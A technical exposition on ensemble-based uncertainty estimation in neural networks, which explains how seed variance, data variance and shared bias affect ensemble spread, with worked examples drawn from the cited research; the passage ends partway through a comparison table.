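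Adlam and Pennington calculated the bias and every variance term for these models in a limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of features all grow in proportion. Without regularization, the bias never rises as the model gets wider. The variance peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the number of features equals the number of training examples and the model is just wide enough to fit the data exactly. At this width, small changes in the features or the data can change the solution drastically. The diverging terms are all interaction variance. Label noise makes the peak worse, but the peak also occurs without it.

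Near the threshold, the predictions of an ensemble's members therefore differ strongly, and averaging over either seeds or independent datasets removes the peak. For a fixed number of trained models, the best ratio of datasets to seeds is the data-only variance divided by the seed-only variance. Adlam and Pennington found that averaging over seeds is usually more efficient in narrow models, while averaging over datasets is much more efficient in wide ones. So in wide models, the data-only variance, which a deep ensemble cannot measure, is much larger than the seed-only variance.

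What the members of such an ensemble scatter around is the subject of Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They studied random-feature models with more features than examples, fitted exactly with the smallest possible output weights. They proved that the average over infinitely many such models is, at every input, the prediction of one infinitely wide model trained on the same data. Hence

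spread(x) = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

where h is a model of finite width and h∞ the infinitely wide one. The spread is the expected squared change in the prediction from replacing a member with a model of unlimited width. It does not involve the distance from h∞ to the truth.

If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the spread has a closed form. For D features and N examples it is

spread(x) = r²(x) × ‖h∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

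Here r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model of functions) with the same kernel as the infinitely wide model, and ‖h∞‖² measures the complexity of the fitted function. The denominator approaches zero near the interpolation threshold, which reproduces the peak. Further past the threshold, the spread falls roughly as 1/D.

The error of h∞, by contrast, has nothing to do with D. Suppose that there are 1,000 training examples, that at some input the infinitely wide model has a squared reducible error of 4, and that the spread is also 4 with 2,001 features:

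| Features | Spread | Error of the infinitely wide model | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 11,001 | 0.4 | 4 | 9% |
| 101,001 | 0.04 | 4 | 1% |

Averaged over datasets, the constant 4 is squared bias plus data variance. As width grows, the members' predictions become nearly identical but remain 2 away from the best possible prediction. The Gaussian process's posterior variance at this input is the same in every row, so even in this favourable case the spread equals the posterior variance multiplied by a factor that shrinks with width.

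The proportionality also fails for real features. Many networks use ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of the inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the input has few dimensions, the values of such a feature at the training points can determine its value at the query, but the Gaussian calculation treats the two as independent after removing the kernel's correlations. Dern and colleagues found that, with six training points and 200 ReLU features, the spread and the posterior variance differed substantially across the input range. An algorithm that used the spread to choose which inputs to label would then choose different ones from an algorithm that used the posterior variance.

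The equivalence with an infinitely wide model is exact only without regularization. With a small penalty on the output weights, the discrepancy grows at most in proportion to the penalty. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that when the penalty is tuned for the lowest error, one large random-feature model does at least as well as any ensemble with the same total number of features.

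### Disagreement and size in trained networks

Abe and colleagues had already found a similar relation in image classifiers. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single, wider network of a related design. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For each test image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set that classifiers find harder. For the Brier score, as for squared error, the average gain from ensembling is exactly the spread, so images with a high spread tend to be those on which a wider network would do better.

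Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured against the same small network, and an image that this network gets badly wrong leaves room for the ensemble and the wider network to improve. When Abe and colleagues controlled for this, they found that the gains from the ensemble and from the wider network were about as similar as the gains from two ensembles of matched accuracy. This supports the claim that ensembling and widening correct largely the same errors.

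Abe and colleagues also tested whether the spread provides information that a single network does not. The members disagreed more on images from a different source than the training set, as users of ensembles expect, but the individual networks were also less confident on those images. Among images with the same average uncertainty across members, the spread was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar sources, with differences of at most a few percentage points across 13 ensembles. In contrast, when they ran a comparison with exact Bayesian inference, its posterior variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even after they accounted for noise.

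A direct test of width comes from Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, who trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and widened their hidden layers by factors of up to 128. The table gives the average spread, by the entropy formula, on the digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that the networks had not seen:

| Width factor | Accuracy on digits | Spread on digits | Spread on clothing |
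|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 |
| 8 | 98.53% | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| 32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| 128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 |

From the narrowest to the widest networks, the spread on digits fell by three quarters, while the error rate fell by only about a quarter, from 2.03% to 1.50%. The spread can therefore shrink much faster than the error rate. These figures do not give a visible share, because the error rate is not the reducible error under log loss. On pictures of clothing, for which no digit label is correct, the spread halved.

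Kirsch argues that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function whatever their seed, so the spread falls to zero. Under the formula from He et al., the spread can stay above zero because part of the starting function can survive training. In the table, too, the spread does not fall to zero. It barely changed when the width quadrupled from a factor of 32 to 128, whereas a decline proportional to 1/width would have cut it to a quarter. A surviving starting function could explain this, but that is a conjecture, because the formula is for squared error and these networks were classifiers.

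Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network works like an ensemble inside, averaging over many units, so that several wide networks resemble an ensemble of ensembles. To test explicit ensembles of ensembles, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and averaged within each group. Larger groups disagreed less with each other because averaging reduces seed variance. The evidence for hidden ensembles inside one network is weaker. Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide network, and their disagreement was comparable to that of a separately trained ensemble, but the extraction procedure rewarded the subnetworks for using different weights.

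A smaller spread can still rank inputs well. In the same MNIST experiment, the average gap in spread between clothing and digits fell from 0.19 to 0.10 as the networks got wider, but the spread separated the two slightly better. The area under the detection curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, rose from 82.4% to 84.8%. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who did the original version of this experiment in 2024, found much worse detection in wider networks trained on CIFAR-10. Whether or not detection improves with width, a threshold on the spread that works for one network size may be useless for another.

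### Networks that learn features

The kernel formulas and the random-feature results describe lazy training, in which a network's features hardly change. Networks used in practice usually learn features, which changes both the size of the spread and what the members have in common.

In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training on fitting noiseless polynomials, where the true answer is known. For each setting, they trained 400 networks, one for every combination of 20 datasets and 20 seeds. They subtracted each network's starting function from its output, which removed the floor that He and colleagues' formula allows. At any given dataset size, networks that learned features had less seed variance than lazy ones.

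In these experiments, however, most of the variance came from the seed rather than the dataset, and the fraction of the error that ensembling removed rose steadily as the training set grew, eventually exceeding half. This happened because the error of an infinitely wide network on this task falls as 1/P² for P training examples, while the seed variance of a network of width N levels off at about 1/N. The two are equal when P is about √N, and the measured crossover followed that rule. Quadrupling the width therefore only doubles the amount of data at which seed variance makes up half the error.

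The spread isn't always a small part of the error in large models. More width lowers its share of the error, but more data at a fixed width can raise it. The task favoured the second effect because the labels had no noise and the networks could learn the target, so every part of the error except the seed variance shrank quickly.

Dern and colleagues' equivalence between a large ensemble and a wide model holds only in part. In their test on neural networks that predict Californian house prices from 12,000 examples, ensembles had roughly the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, studied harder tasks, including ImageNet and language modelling, and used a scaling of the weights under which even infinitely wide networks learn features.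 The seed variance fell as 1/width, as in the random-feature models. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports that networks approach their infinite-width behaviour faster when they learn features more strongly.

But averaging many narrow networks did not reproduce a wide one. A single wide network beat large ensembles of narrow ones, and the difference was greater on harder tasks. Vyas and colleagues call this difference the bias of narrower width. It is a bias relative to the infinitely wide network, not to the truth. In squared-error terms, the expected squared distance from one member to the wide network is

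spread + (ensemble mean − wide network)²

For random features the second term is zero, so the spread measures everything that greater width would change. In the narrow networks in these experiments, however, the shared shortfall accounted for much more of the loss than the seed variance. Members of such an ensemble can therefore agree closely on a prediction that a wider network trained on the same data would correct.

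## Variation that comes from the training sample

A wider network does not help if the training sample is unrepresentative, as when the sales register contains a run of forced sales in the flat's district. Adding seeds does not reveal the problem either, because all networks trained on one dataset share the same dataset effect b(D), and its variance cannot be measured from a single value. Jiménez and colleagues confirmed in a synthetic experiment that ensemble spread omits this variation. Measuring it requires several datasets.

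### Several seeds on each of several datasets

In a simulation, we can draw any number K of datasets and train S networks on each, using a new seed for every network. For each dataset, we compute the sample variance of the S predictions, dividing by S − 1. We then average these variances over the datasets to get W, which estimates the seed variance. Next, we average the S predictions for each dataset and compute B, the sample variance of these K averages.

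B overstates the data variance, because an average over a few seeds still deviates from the average over all seeds. The variance of that deviation is the seed variance divided by S, so

E[B] = data variance + seed variance / S

estimated data variance = B − W / S

Suppose we draw three registers and train two networks on each to price the flat, in thousands of euros:

| | First network | Second network | Average | Variance |
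|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register 1 | 279 | 283 | 281 | 8 |
| Register 2 | 290 | 298 | 294 | 32 |
| Register 3 | 284 | 294 | 289 | 50 |

W is the mean of the last column, 30. The three averages have a mean of 288 and a sample variance of (49 + 36 + 1) / 2 = 43, which is B. The estimated data variance is B − W / S = 43 − 30 / 2 = 28. This is about equal to the seed variance of 30, whereas the uncorrected value of 43 would make the sample seem to matter more than the seed. Estimates from so few networks are very rough, and B − W / S can even be negative.

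The correction requires new seeds for each dataset. If the same S seeds are reused for every dataset, the seed effects a(s) shift all the averages equally and drop out of B. Only the interaction variance divided by S then inflates B, so subtracting W / S removes too much.

### Disjoint subsets and the bootstrap

Outside simulations, researchers usually have only one dataset and have to approximate drawing new ones. One way is to split it into disjoint subsets. Five subsets of 2,000 sales each are independent samples of the market, as the method requires, but the user trains on the full register of 10,000. Networks trained on the smaller subsets vary more from sample to sample than networks trained on 10,000 sales would, and they may also have a different bias.

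Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, turned this inflation to advantage. They train one network on each of K subsets. If data variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the variance among these networks is K times the full-size data variance, plus the seed variance. Dividing by K leaves

data variance + seed variance / K

which is the variance of the averaged prediction of a K-member deep ensemble trained on all the data. With a data variance of 28, a seed variance of 30 and five subsets, the networks have a variance of 5 × 28 + 30 = 170, and a fifth of that is 34, or 28 + 6. The method needs no more training runs than the ensemble itself. Training a whole ensemble on each subset would give too low an answer, because it would divide the seed variance by K twice.

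The calculation depends on how fast data variance falls as the dataset grows. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) observed that it fell more slowly than 1/n in small regression networks, at a rate closer to 1/√n. At that rate, the five networks would have a variance of about 93, and the method would give 19 instead of 34. In a June 2023 note, Huang and colleagues called some of their paper's assumptions too restrictive, including that the effects of seed and sample are uncorrelated.

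The bootstrap creates each new dataset by resampling the original one, so the new datasets are the same size as the original but are not independent. A variant called the Bayesian bootstrap keeps every example but gives each a random weight. The hope is that refitted networks vary around the original fit about as much as the original fit would vary across fresh samples.

Both versions give each network less information than the original dataset contains. If we repeatedly draw a new dataset and resample it, the average over the resampled dataset varies about as much as an average over half as many fresh examples. Resampling also can't add information that the original sample lacks. In the two-weight model of the previous section, the training set held only the example (1, 0), so every resample is identical. The bootstrap estimate of data variance would be zero, even if other samples from the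 source would have revealed the second weight.

Resampling single examples also assumes that they are independent. For networks that model the forces between atoms, *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) therefore resamples whole atomic configurations instead of individual data points.

### Resampling and seeds in four classification tasks

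Jain and Bates used the bootstrap to defend deep ensembles. The quantity they want to estimate is the mutual information between the outcome and the network's weights, which is the Bayesian measure behind the entropy formula for the spread. They prove that for large datasets and two classes it is approximately

Var(p̂) / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability of one class and Var(p̂) is the variance of its estimate, which falls as 1/n. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02. The formula gives 0.0008 where p is 0.5 and 0.0042 where p is 0.95, so the same scatter counts about five times as much where the outcome is nearly certain.

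Their bootstrap estimator refits the model many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples, and applies the entropy formula to the refitted models. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the mutual information approaches 1 as the dataset grows. In a simulated logistic regression, 100 refitted models closely resembled 100 draws from the exact posterior.

A refitted network depends on both its resampled dataset D and its seed s. Writing p(D, s) for its predicted probabilities, Jain and Bates split the estimate into two parts that add up to the whole:

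- resampling part = H(E_D,s[p]) − E_D[H(E_s[p])]
- seed part = E_D[H(E_s[p]) − E_s[H(p)]]

The resampling part measures how much the seed-averaged predictions differ between resampled datasets. The seed part is the ordinary ensemble spread, averaged over the resampled datasets.

For each task except ImageNet, they trained an ordinary ensemble of ten networks on the full data, then ten networks on each of ten resampled datasets, 110 in all. For ImageNet, they trained four networks on the full data and four on each of four resampled datasets, 20 in all. They trained the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers from scratch, with the ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images labelled benign or malignant, they trained a small network on features from a pretrained one. For AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, they fine-tuned a small pretrained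 language model.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary spread relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ordinary spread and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The relative sizes are slopes of lines fitted through the origin, with one point per test input. The resampling part is about a fifth to a half as large as the seed part, and an ordinary ensemble recovers 83 to 94% of the seed part. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of an asymptotically correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They add that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data.

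### Whether seeds supply most of the variance

A flaw in Jain and Bates's measurement makes their result look weaker than it is. They estimated both parts with plain averages over the networks, so each dataset's average still contains some seed variance, which counts towards the resampling part. If every dataset had new seeds, the algebra for squared error suggests that this raises the slope by about one divided by the number of seeds. ImageNet had four seeds, so leftover seed variance could account for half of its slope of 0.50. The other slopes would fall by 0.10, to about 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.45 for ISIC and 0.32 for AG News. The entropy formula follows this algebra only approximately, but the bias is in the same direction.

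Resampling also increases the seed part. Single networks trained on the reweighted data were less accurate than those trained on the full data (80% versus 83% on CIFAR-10 and 51% versus 55% on ImageNet), and they disagreed more across seeds. The ordinary spread is therefore smaller than the seed part. Dividing by the ordinary spread instead of the seed part would raise the slopes by 6 to 20%, which is too little to overturn the result.

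The slopes are weak evidence about the inputs where a low spread is most misleading. On these inputs, the networks agree across seeds, but their predictions would all change if they were trained on another dataset. A line fitted through the origin depends mainly on inputs with a large seed part, so these inputs have almost no influence on its slope.

The link to Bayesian uncertainty is a deeper problem. The theorem requires that the model family contain the true distribution, so approximation error is zero by assumption, and the remaining bias becomes negligible as the dataset grows. It also requires that the parameters be identifiable, so that no two settings of the weights describe the same distribution. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both conditions are doubtful for deep networks. If a single best setting exists and training finds it, every seed leads to nearly the same function, and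 the seed part's share of the estimate shrinks toward zero. The large seed parts in the four tasks are therefore evidence that the theorem's conditions do not hold there, and the theorem cannot show that the seed part measures Bayesian uncertainty.

In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out that in linear regression, when the training loss has a single minimum, an ensemble that varies only the seed consists of identical models. Its spread is zero, although the posterior still has positive variance. Osband and colleagues' method avoids this by randomizing each member's labels and prior.

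Even when the seed causes most of a single network's variance, it may not cause most of the variance in the averaged prediction. With ten members and the corrected slope for AG News, the seed contributes 0.10 and the sample 0.32, so about three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the sample. On CIFAR-10, about half does. The advice to train a bigger ensemble instead of collecting data therefore holds for the first few members but becomes weaker as more are added.

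Other experiments differ on which source is larger, and their conditions may explain why. In 2021 Huang and colleagues trained networks to predict a sum of sines from noisy labels, and checked their estimates against 100 freshly drawn datasets. As the training set grew from 200 to 1,000 examples, the data variance fell roughly as 1/n while the seed variance hardly changed. Adding input variables increased both, but the seed variance grew much faster. Their estimate of the data variance was more than four times the seed variance with two inputs and 200 examples, but only about one eighth of it with 32 inputs and 1,000 examples.

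In experiments on five small real datasets, including Boston house prices and concrete strength, seed variance was larger than data variance. On a wine quality dataset it was 20 times as large. Both were measured at only one input, where every feature had its average value. In linear regression, predictions at that point vary least from sample to sample, so this choice may have made the data variance look small.

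Sluijterman and colleagues reached a different result with several of the same datasets. They fitted a random forest to each real dataset and treated it as the truth, so they could simulate many sets of labels. They trained 50 networks, each on a different set of labels, to estimate the seed and data variance together, and another 50 on a single set to estimate the seed variance alone. The difference between the two estimates gave the data variance. Averaged over inputs, the data variance was between 37% and 51% of the total on four datasets. On a larger dataset about protein structure, the data variance dominated when there were fewer than 5,000 training examples. These figures leave out part of the data variance, because the inputs were the same in every simulated dataset.

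Label noise, which differs from sample to sample, probably explains much of the disagreement. The forest simulations contain a lot of label noise, whereas the networks in the previous section whose variance came mostly from the seed had noiseless labels, and standard image collections have few wrong labels. Sample size also matters: ISIC, with only 900 images, had the largest slope of the four tasks. Someone with a few thousand noisy records cannot assume that the seed contributes more variance than the training sample, as it does in large image classifiers.

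### Cancelling the effect of the seed

The nested design takes a lot of compute. Fifty resampled datasets with five seeds each require 250 training runs, and each five-seed average still contains a fifth of the seed variance. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) describes a way to remove the seed's effect with one extra network.

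It relies on the formula for very wide networks, in which the trained network equals its starting function f₀ plus a correction fitted to the labels. With a small penalty on movement away from the starting weights, the formula has the form

f(x) = f₀(x) + A(x) (y − f₀(X))

where A(x) depends on the inputs and the kernel but not on the seed. Huang and colleagues train a second network from the same starting weights on the same inputs, with every label set to zero. This network ends at f₀(x) − A(x) f₀(X). Subtracting it from the first leaves A(x) y, which contains no trace of the starting weights. If the starting functions average to zero over seeds, the result is exactly the mean prediction of an infinitely large ensemble.

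Their reported prediction errors are consistent with the rule that averaging M members divides the seed variance by M. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error, in units of 10⁻⁴, was 31.6 for one network and 7.4 for the corrected prediction, so the seed accounted for about 24.2. By the rule, an ensemble of five should have an error of 7.4 + 24.2 / 5 = 12.2, and the measured value was 12.

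Once the seed's effect is removed, predictions from different datasets differ only because of the data, so no subtraction is necessary. Huang and colleagues compute corrected predictions on disjoint subsets or bootstrap samples, then calculate a confidence interval from the scatter of those predictions. Two subsets with two networks each are enough in principle, but a 95% interval based on only two values is wide, extending almost 13 standard errors in each direction. The subset method suits large datasets because each network trains on only part of the data. For small datasets, Huang and colleagues recommend the bootstrap.

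They tested the intervals on 16 combinations of dataset size and number of inputs, drawing 100 datasets for each. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 95 to 99% of cases with subsets and in 97 to 100% with the bootstrap. Intervals from dropout, which randomly switches off units to produce varying predictions, contained it in 86 to 99%.

These tests met the method's requirements unusually well. The true function was a smooth sum of sines with almost no noise, and each hidden layer had 32 units per training example (32,768 units for 1,024 examples). The theory covers squared error and networks whose features hardly change during training. The interval also surrounds the prediction the procedure would reach with unlimited data, which matches the true function only if the approximation error is negligible.

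### Why bootstrapped ensembles often predict worse

A simpler way to include some data variance in an ensemble's disagreement is to train each member on its own resampled dataset. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues rejected this. They argued that deep networks usually perform better with more data, and noted that another group had also found that training on the entire dataset worked better. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested a common explanation, that resampled datasets contain too few distinct examples. Even after they adjusted for this, bootstrapped ensembles brought no benefit over simpler baselines.

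Later results fit that finding. Jain and Bates's reweighted networks lost accuracy even though they trained on every example. The loss can be small on easy tasks. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) compares ensembles of four networks and reports 99.17% accuracy on MNIST with random example weights and 99.33% with different seeds alone. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracies are 91.21% and 91.52%, respectively. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) still warns that a bootstrapped ensemble may do worse than one network trained on all the data.

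The variance decomposition helps explain the loss. Uneven weights make each member less accurate, and averaging removes most of the scatter that resampling added. But all the resampled datasets come from one original, so its peculiarities, such as the forced sales, remain in the average. Averaging over resamples therefore leaves most of the data variance in place, which averaging over independent datasets would reduce. Bootstrapping does improve decision trees, because their predictions jump when the data change slightly and averaging smooths out the jumps. In neural networks, averaging over seeds already provides much of that benefit.

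The accuracy of an averaged prediction does not measure how much that prediction would change with another dataset, so Nixon and colleagues went too far when they took their result to cast doubt on data randomization as a source of uncertainty in deep learning. Dwaracherla and colleagues also objected that the experiments used small ensembles and tasks with little noise, and scored predictions one input at a time. Scoring predictions for several inputs jointly also tests whether the ensemble captures which of its errors are correlated.

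Dwaracherla and colleagues proved for linear regression that resampling matters when the signal-to-noise ratio varies between inputs. Suppose two districts have equally many sales, but prices are much noisier in one, so the data determine its average price less precisely. Ensemble members that differ only in their random prior functions cannot reflect this, because their disagreement does not depend on the label noise. Members trained on labels with extra noise, scaled to the noise in each district, disagree more in the noisier one.

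Sluijterman and colleagues measure the disagreement without the loss of accuracy. They train an ordinary ensemble on the full data and use it for all predictions. They also save a copy of each member after 70% of its training, then repeat the last 30% on the copy with new labels drawn from the distribution that the fully trained member predicts. Starting late keeps the copy close to the original member's solution, so the two should differ mainly because of the labels. The average squared difference between each member and its copy estimates the data variance, and the confidence interval adds this to the seed variance left in the averaged prediction.

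They compared methods on simulated versions of eight benchmark datasets, drawing 100 sets of labels for each. They scored each method by the average squared gap between an 80% interval's intended and actual coverage at each input. Their method beat the ordinary ensemble on seven of the eight datasets. On the concrete data it scored 0.026, against 0.082 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.33 for plain bootstrapping. Plain bootstrapping's prediction error was also often about 20% higher. The ordinary ensemble's interval was too narrow even though it used the whole spread rather than a fifth of it.

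The repeated training takes 30% more computation than an ordinary ensemble and captures only the part of the data variance that comes from noisy labels. At some inputs, the new intervals still missed the truth far more often than they should. All the members were wrong in the same direction at those inputs on nearly every simulated dataset, and neither variance estimate includes that error.

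## Bias that all members share

For some inputs, such as flats beside the new metro station, networks err in the same direction whatever their seed and training sample. Neither adding seeds nor redrawing the dataset reveals this error, because the ensemble averages all fall on the same side of the truth.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

The effect is easiest to calculate when the model family is too small and nothing else can go wrong. Let the outcome be y = x², without noise, for inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Every member of the ensemble is a straight line, trained on squared error with ample data. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the average point (1/2, 1/3), which gives

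f(x) = x − 1/6

The squared error of a straight line has a single minimum, so every seed produces the same line and the spread is zero at every input. Another large sample from the same source would also produce this line, so the data variance is zero too.

The line is still wrong almost everywhere. It is 1/6 too low at both ends, predicting −1/6 instead of 0 at x = 0 and 5/6 instead of 1 at x = 1, and it is 1/12 too high at x = 1/2. The mean squared error over the interval is 1/180, or about 0.0056. All of it is squared bias, so the visible share is zero. More data would not reduce this error, but adding an x² term to the model would remove it.

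### Approximation error and estimation bias

Bias differs from approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the family, although the example suggests that they are the same. Brown and Ali (2024) show the difference and work out how the two are related in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*. Some textbooks equate them. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, describes approximation error as what statisticians call bias.

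Approximation error is the reducible error of the best predictor in the family, the one we would choose if we knew the true distribution. Squared bias is the reducible error of the average prediction over all datasets and seeds. The difference between them is the estimation bias, so, averaged over inputs,

squared bias = approximation error + estimation bias

Brown and Ali prove this for a broad class of losses, including squared error and log loss, using the kind of average that matches each loss.

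With ample data, the average fitted line is the best line, so the estimation bias is zero. Suppose instead that each training set has only two points, at x₁ and x₂. The fitted line passes through both, with slope x₁ + x₂ and intercept −x₁x₂. Averaged over all possible pairs, this is the line x − 1/4, which is 1/12 below the best line everywhere. The squared bias rises to 1/80, of which 1/180 is approximation error and 1/144 is estimation bias. Brown and Ali treat the estimation bias of ordinary least squares as zero, which is right if the true function is linear or the data are ample, but not for a few points on a curve.

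Regularization causes estimation bias even with unlimited data. If a penalty on the slope halves it, the fitted line becomes x/2 + 1/12 and the squared bias is 19/720, or about 0.026, nearly five times as large as without the penalty. The approximation error is still 1/180 because the family still contains the line x − 1/6, and the remaining 1/48 is estimation bias. The spread is zero in all three cases.

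Estimation bias can also be negative, because an average of models may lie outside the family. Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, which predict one value below a threshold and another above it. Suppose the truth is 0 for inputs from 0 to 1, 1 from there to 2, and 2 from there to 3. Two stumps tie for best:

| | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
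| Truth | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Stump with threshold 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| Stump with threshold 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Average of the two | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 1/24 |

The approximation error is 1/6. If training produces each stump half the time, the squared bias is 1/24, so the estimation bias is 1/24 − 1/6 = −1/8. The variance is 1/8, so the expected error of a single stump is 1/24 + 1/8 = 1/6, the same as the approximation error.

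If the seed decides which stump training finds, this variance is the ensemble spread. Each member is then as good as any in the family, so all of its error is approximation error, yet the spread equals three quarters of that error. The spread always omits bias, but it omits approximation error only to the extent that the members share it. The same can happen with neural networks, because the average of two networks of a given size is usually not a network of that size.

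A low bias therefore does not prove that the family is large enough. When Brown and Ali fitted regression trees of increasing depth to simulated data, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, but the approximation error did not.

### How bias becomes reported noise

The members of a regression ensemble predict a variance as well as a mean, and this variance is where much of the missing error goes. Recall the training loss, ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²). For a fixed mean μ, setting its derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best σ² is the average of (y − μ)². The network can only learn how far outcomes fall from its own mean, not how far they fall from the true one. By the same algebra that separated noise from reducible error,

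expected reported noise at x = true noise at x + (m(x) − μ(x))²

where m(x) is again the true mean outcome. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derived this for a single noise level shared by all inputs and extended it to noise that varies with the input.

Suppose the outcomes in the straight-line example have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or a variance of 0.01, and the predicted variance can take any value at any input:

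| Input | True noise | Squared bias | Reported noise | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0 |

At x = 0, almost three quarters of the reported noise is bias. The total is still correct, because 0.038 is the expected squared error of the prediction there, so testing whether the intervals contain the right fraction of new outcomes would not reveal the problem. The error is in the split between noise and reducible error, which users need to judge whether the prediction can be improved. Someone who reads these numbers in the usual way would wrongly conclude that the model has learned all it can at x = 0.

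Classifiers have no separate variance output, but the entropy formula misplaces the error in the same way. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise, with all four positions equally common. A logistic regression bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the two inputs, so the best it can do is predict 50% for every position. If every member does this, the spread is zero and the formula counts the full 1 bit of entropy as noise, although the switches determine the label exactly.

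In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use the example of a linear model fitted to quadratic data to show that researchers disagree about what to call this error. Some count it as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it while the model family stays the same, while others count it as epistemic because a better family would remove it. Someone who knew the true distribution would not make this error, so it is not noise in the sense used so far.

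The reported noise includes bias only where that bias causes errors on the training data. The derivation treats the mean as fixed, but a flexible network can fit its training labels so closely that its training errors are much smaller than its errors on new data. In the earlier model with two weights, the members fit their one training example perfectly but miss by 5 at the query. A variance output would have had no training error to learn from, so the error at the query would appear in neither the spread nor the reported noise.

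*A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a study of wind power forecasting, adds a bias term to the usual noise and spread terms but does not estimate it. The study states that if the model family is too limited, noise and spread together fall short of the total by the amount of the bias. This appears to conflict with the straight-line example, where there is no shortfall because the noise estimate has already absorbed the bias. The shortfall occurs when the noise estimate is accurate or too low.

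Zhang and colleagues propose a partial correction that estimates the noise in each training label individually and constrains these estimates to average zero. The estimated noise variance should then equal the true noise variance plus the variance of the model's misses across inputs, instead of their mean square, so the method removes a miss that is the same everywhere. It would not help the straight line, whose misses at the ends and in the middle cancel out. Another version applies the constraint separately within segments of the data, which by the same algebra would remove each segment's average miss.

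They also point out that the problem is easy to overlook because earlier studies that claimed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty mostly scored the accuracy of the predictions and did not compare the estimated noise with the true noise. On real data, the true noise is usually unknown. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, for example, the spread was close to zero on all datasets while the reported noise was relatively large. Hidden bias would produce this pattern, but so would noisy labels.

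### Eight methods on simulated data

A simulation can settle the question, because the experimenter knows the true mean and noise. In a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a sine function with noise that depends on the input. The noise is low on the left of the input range, where the function is hard to learn, and high on the right.

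They compared each method with what they call the reference distribution, the distribution of a trained network's prediction at a given input when both the dataset and the seed are random, so its variance is the sum of data variance and seed variance. To approximate it, they drew 20 datasets at each of three sizes (50, 100 and 500 points) and trained ten networks on each dataset.

The eight methods included a deep ensemble of ten networks and a bootstrap ensemble whose members each trained on a 60% sample of the data. Dropout and a Gaussian process were two more. Evidential regression trains a single network to output its own epistemic uncertainty. The other three, variational inference, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation, are ways of approximating a Bayesian posterior over the weights. The table gives the variance that each method reports as epistemic uncertainty and the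 mean deviation of its predictions from the true function, averaged over test inputs and five runs:

| | Variance, 100 points | Variance, 500 points | Deviation, 100 points | Deviation, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
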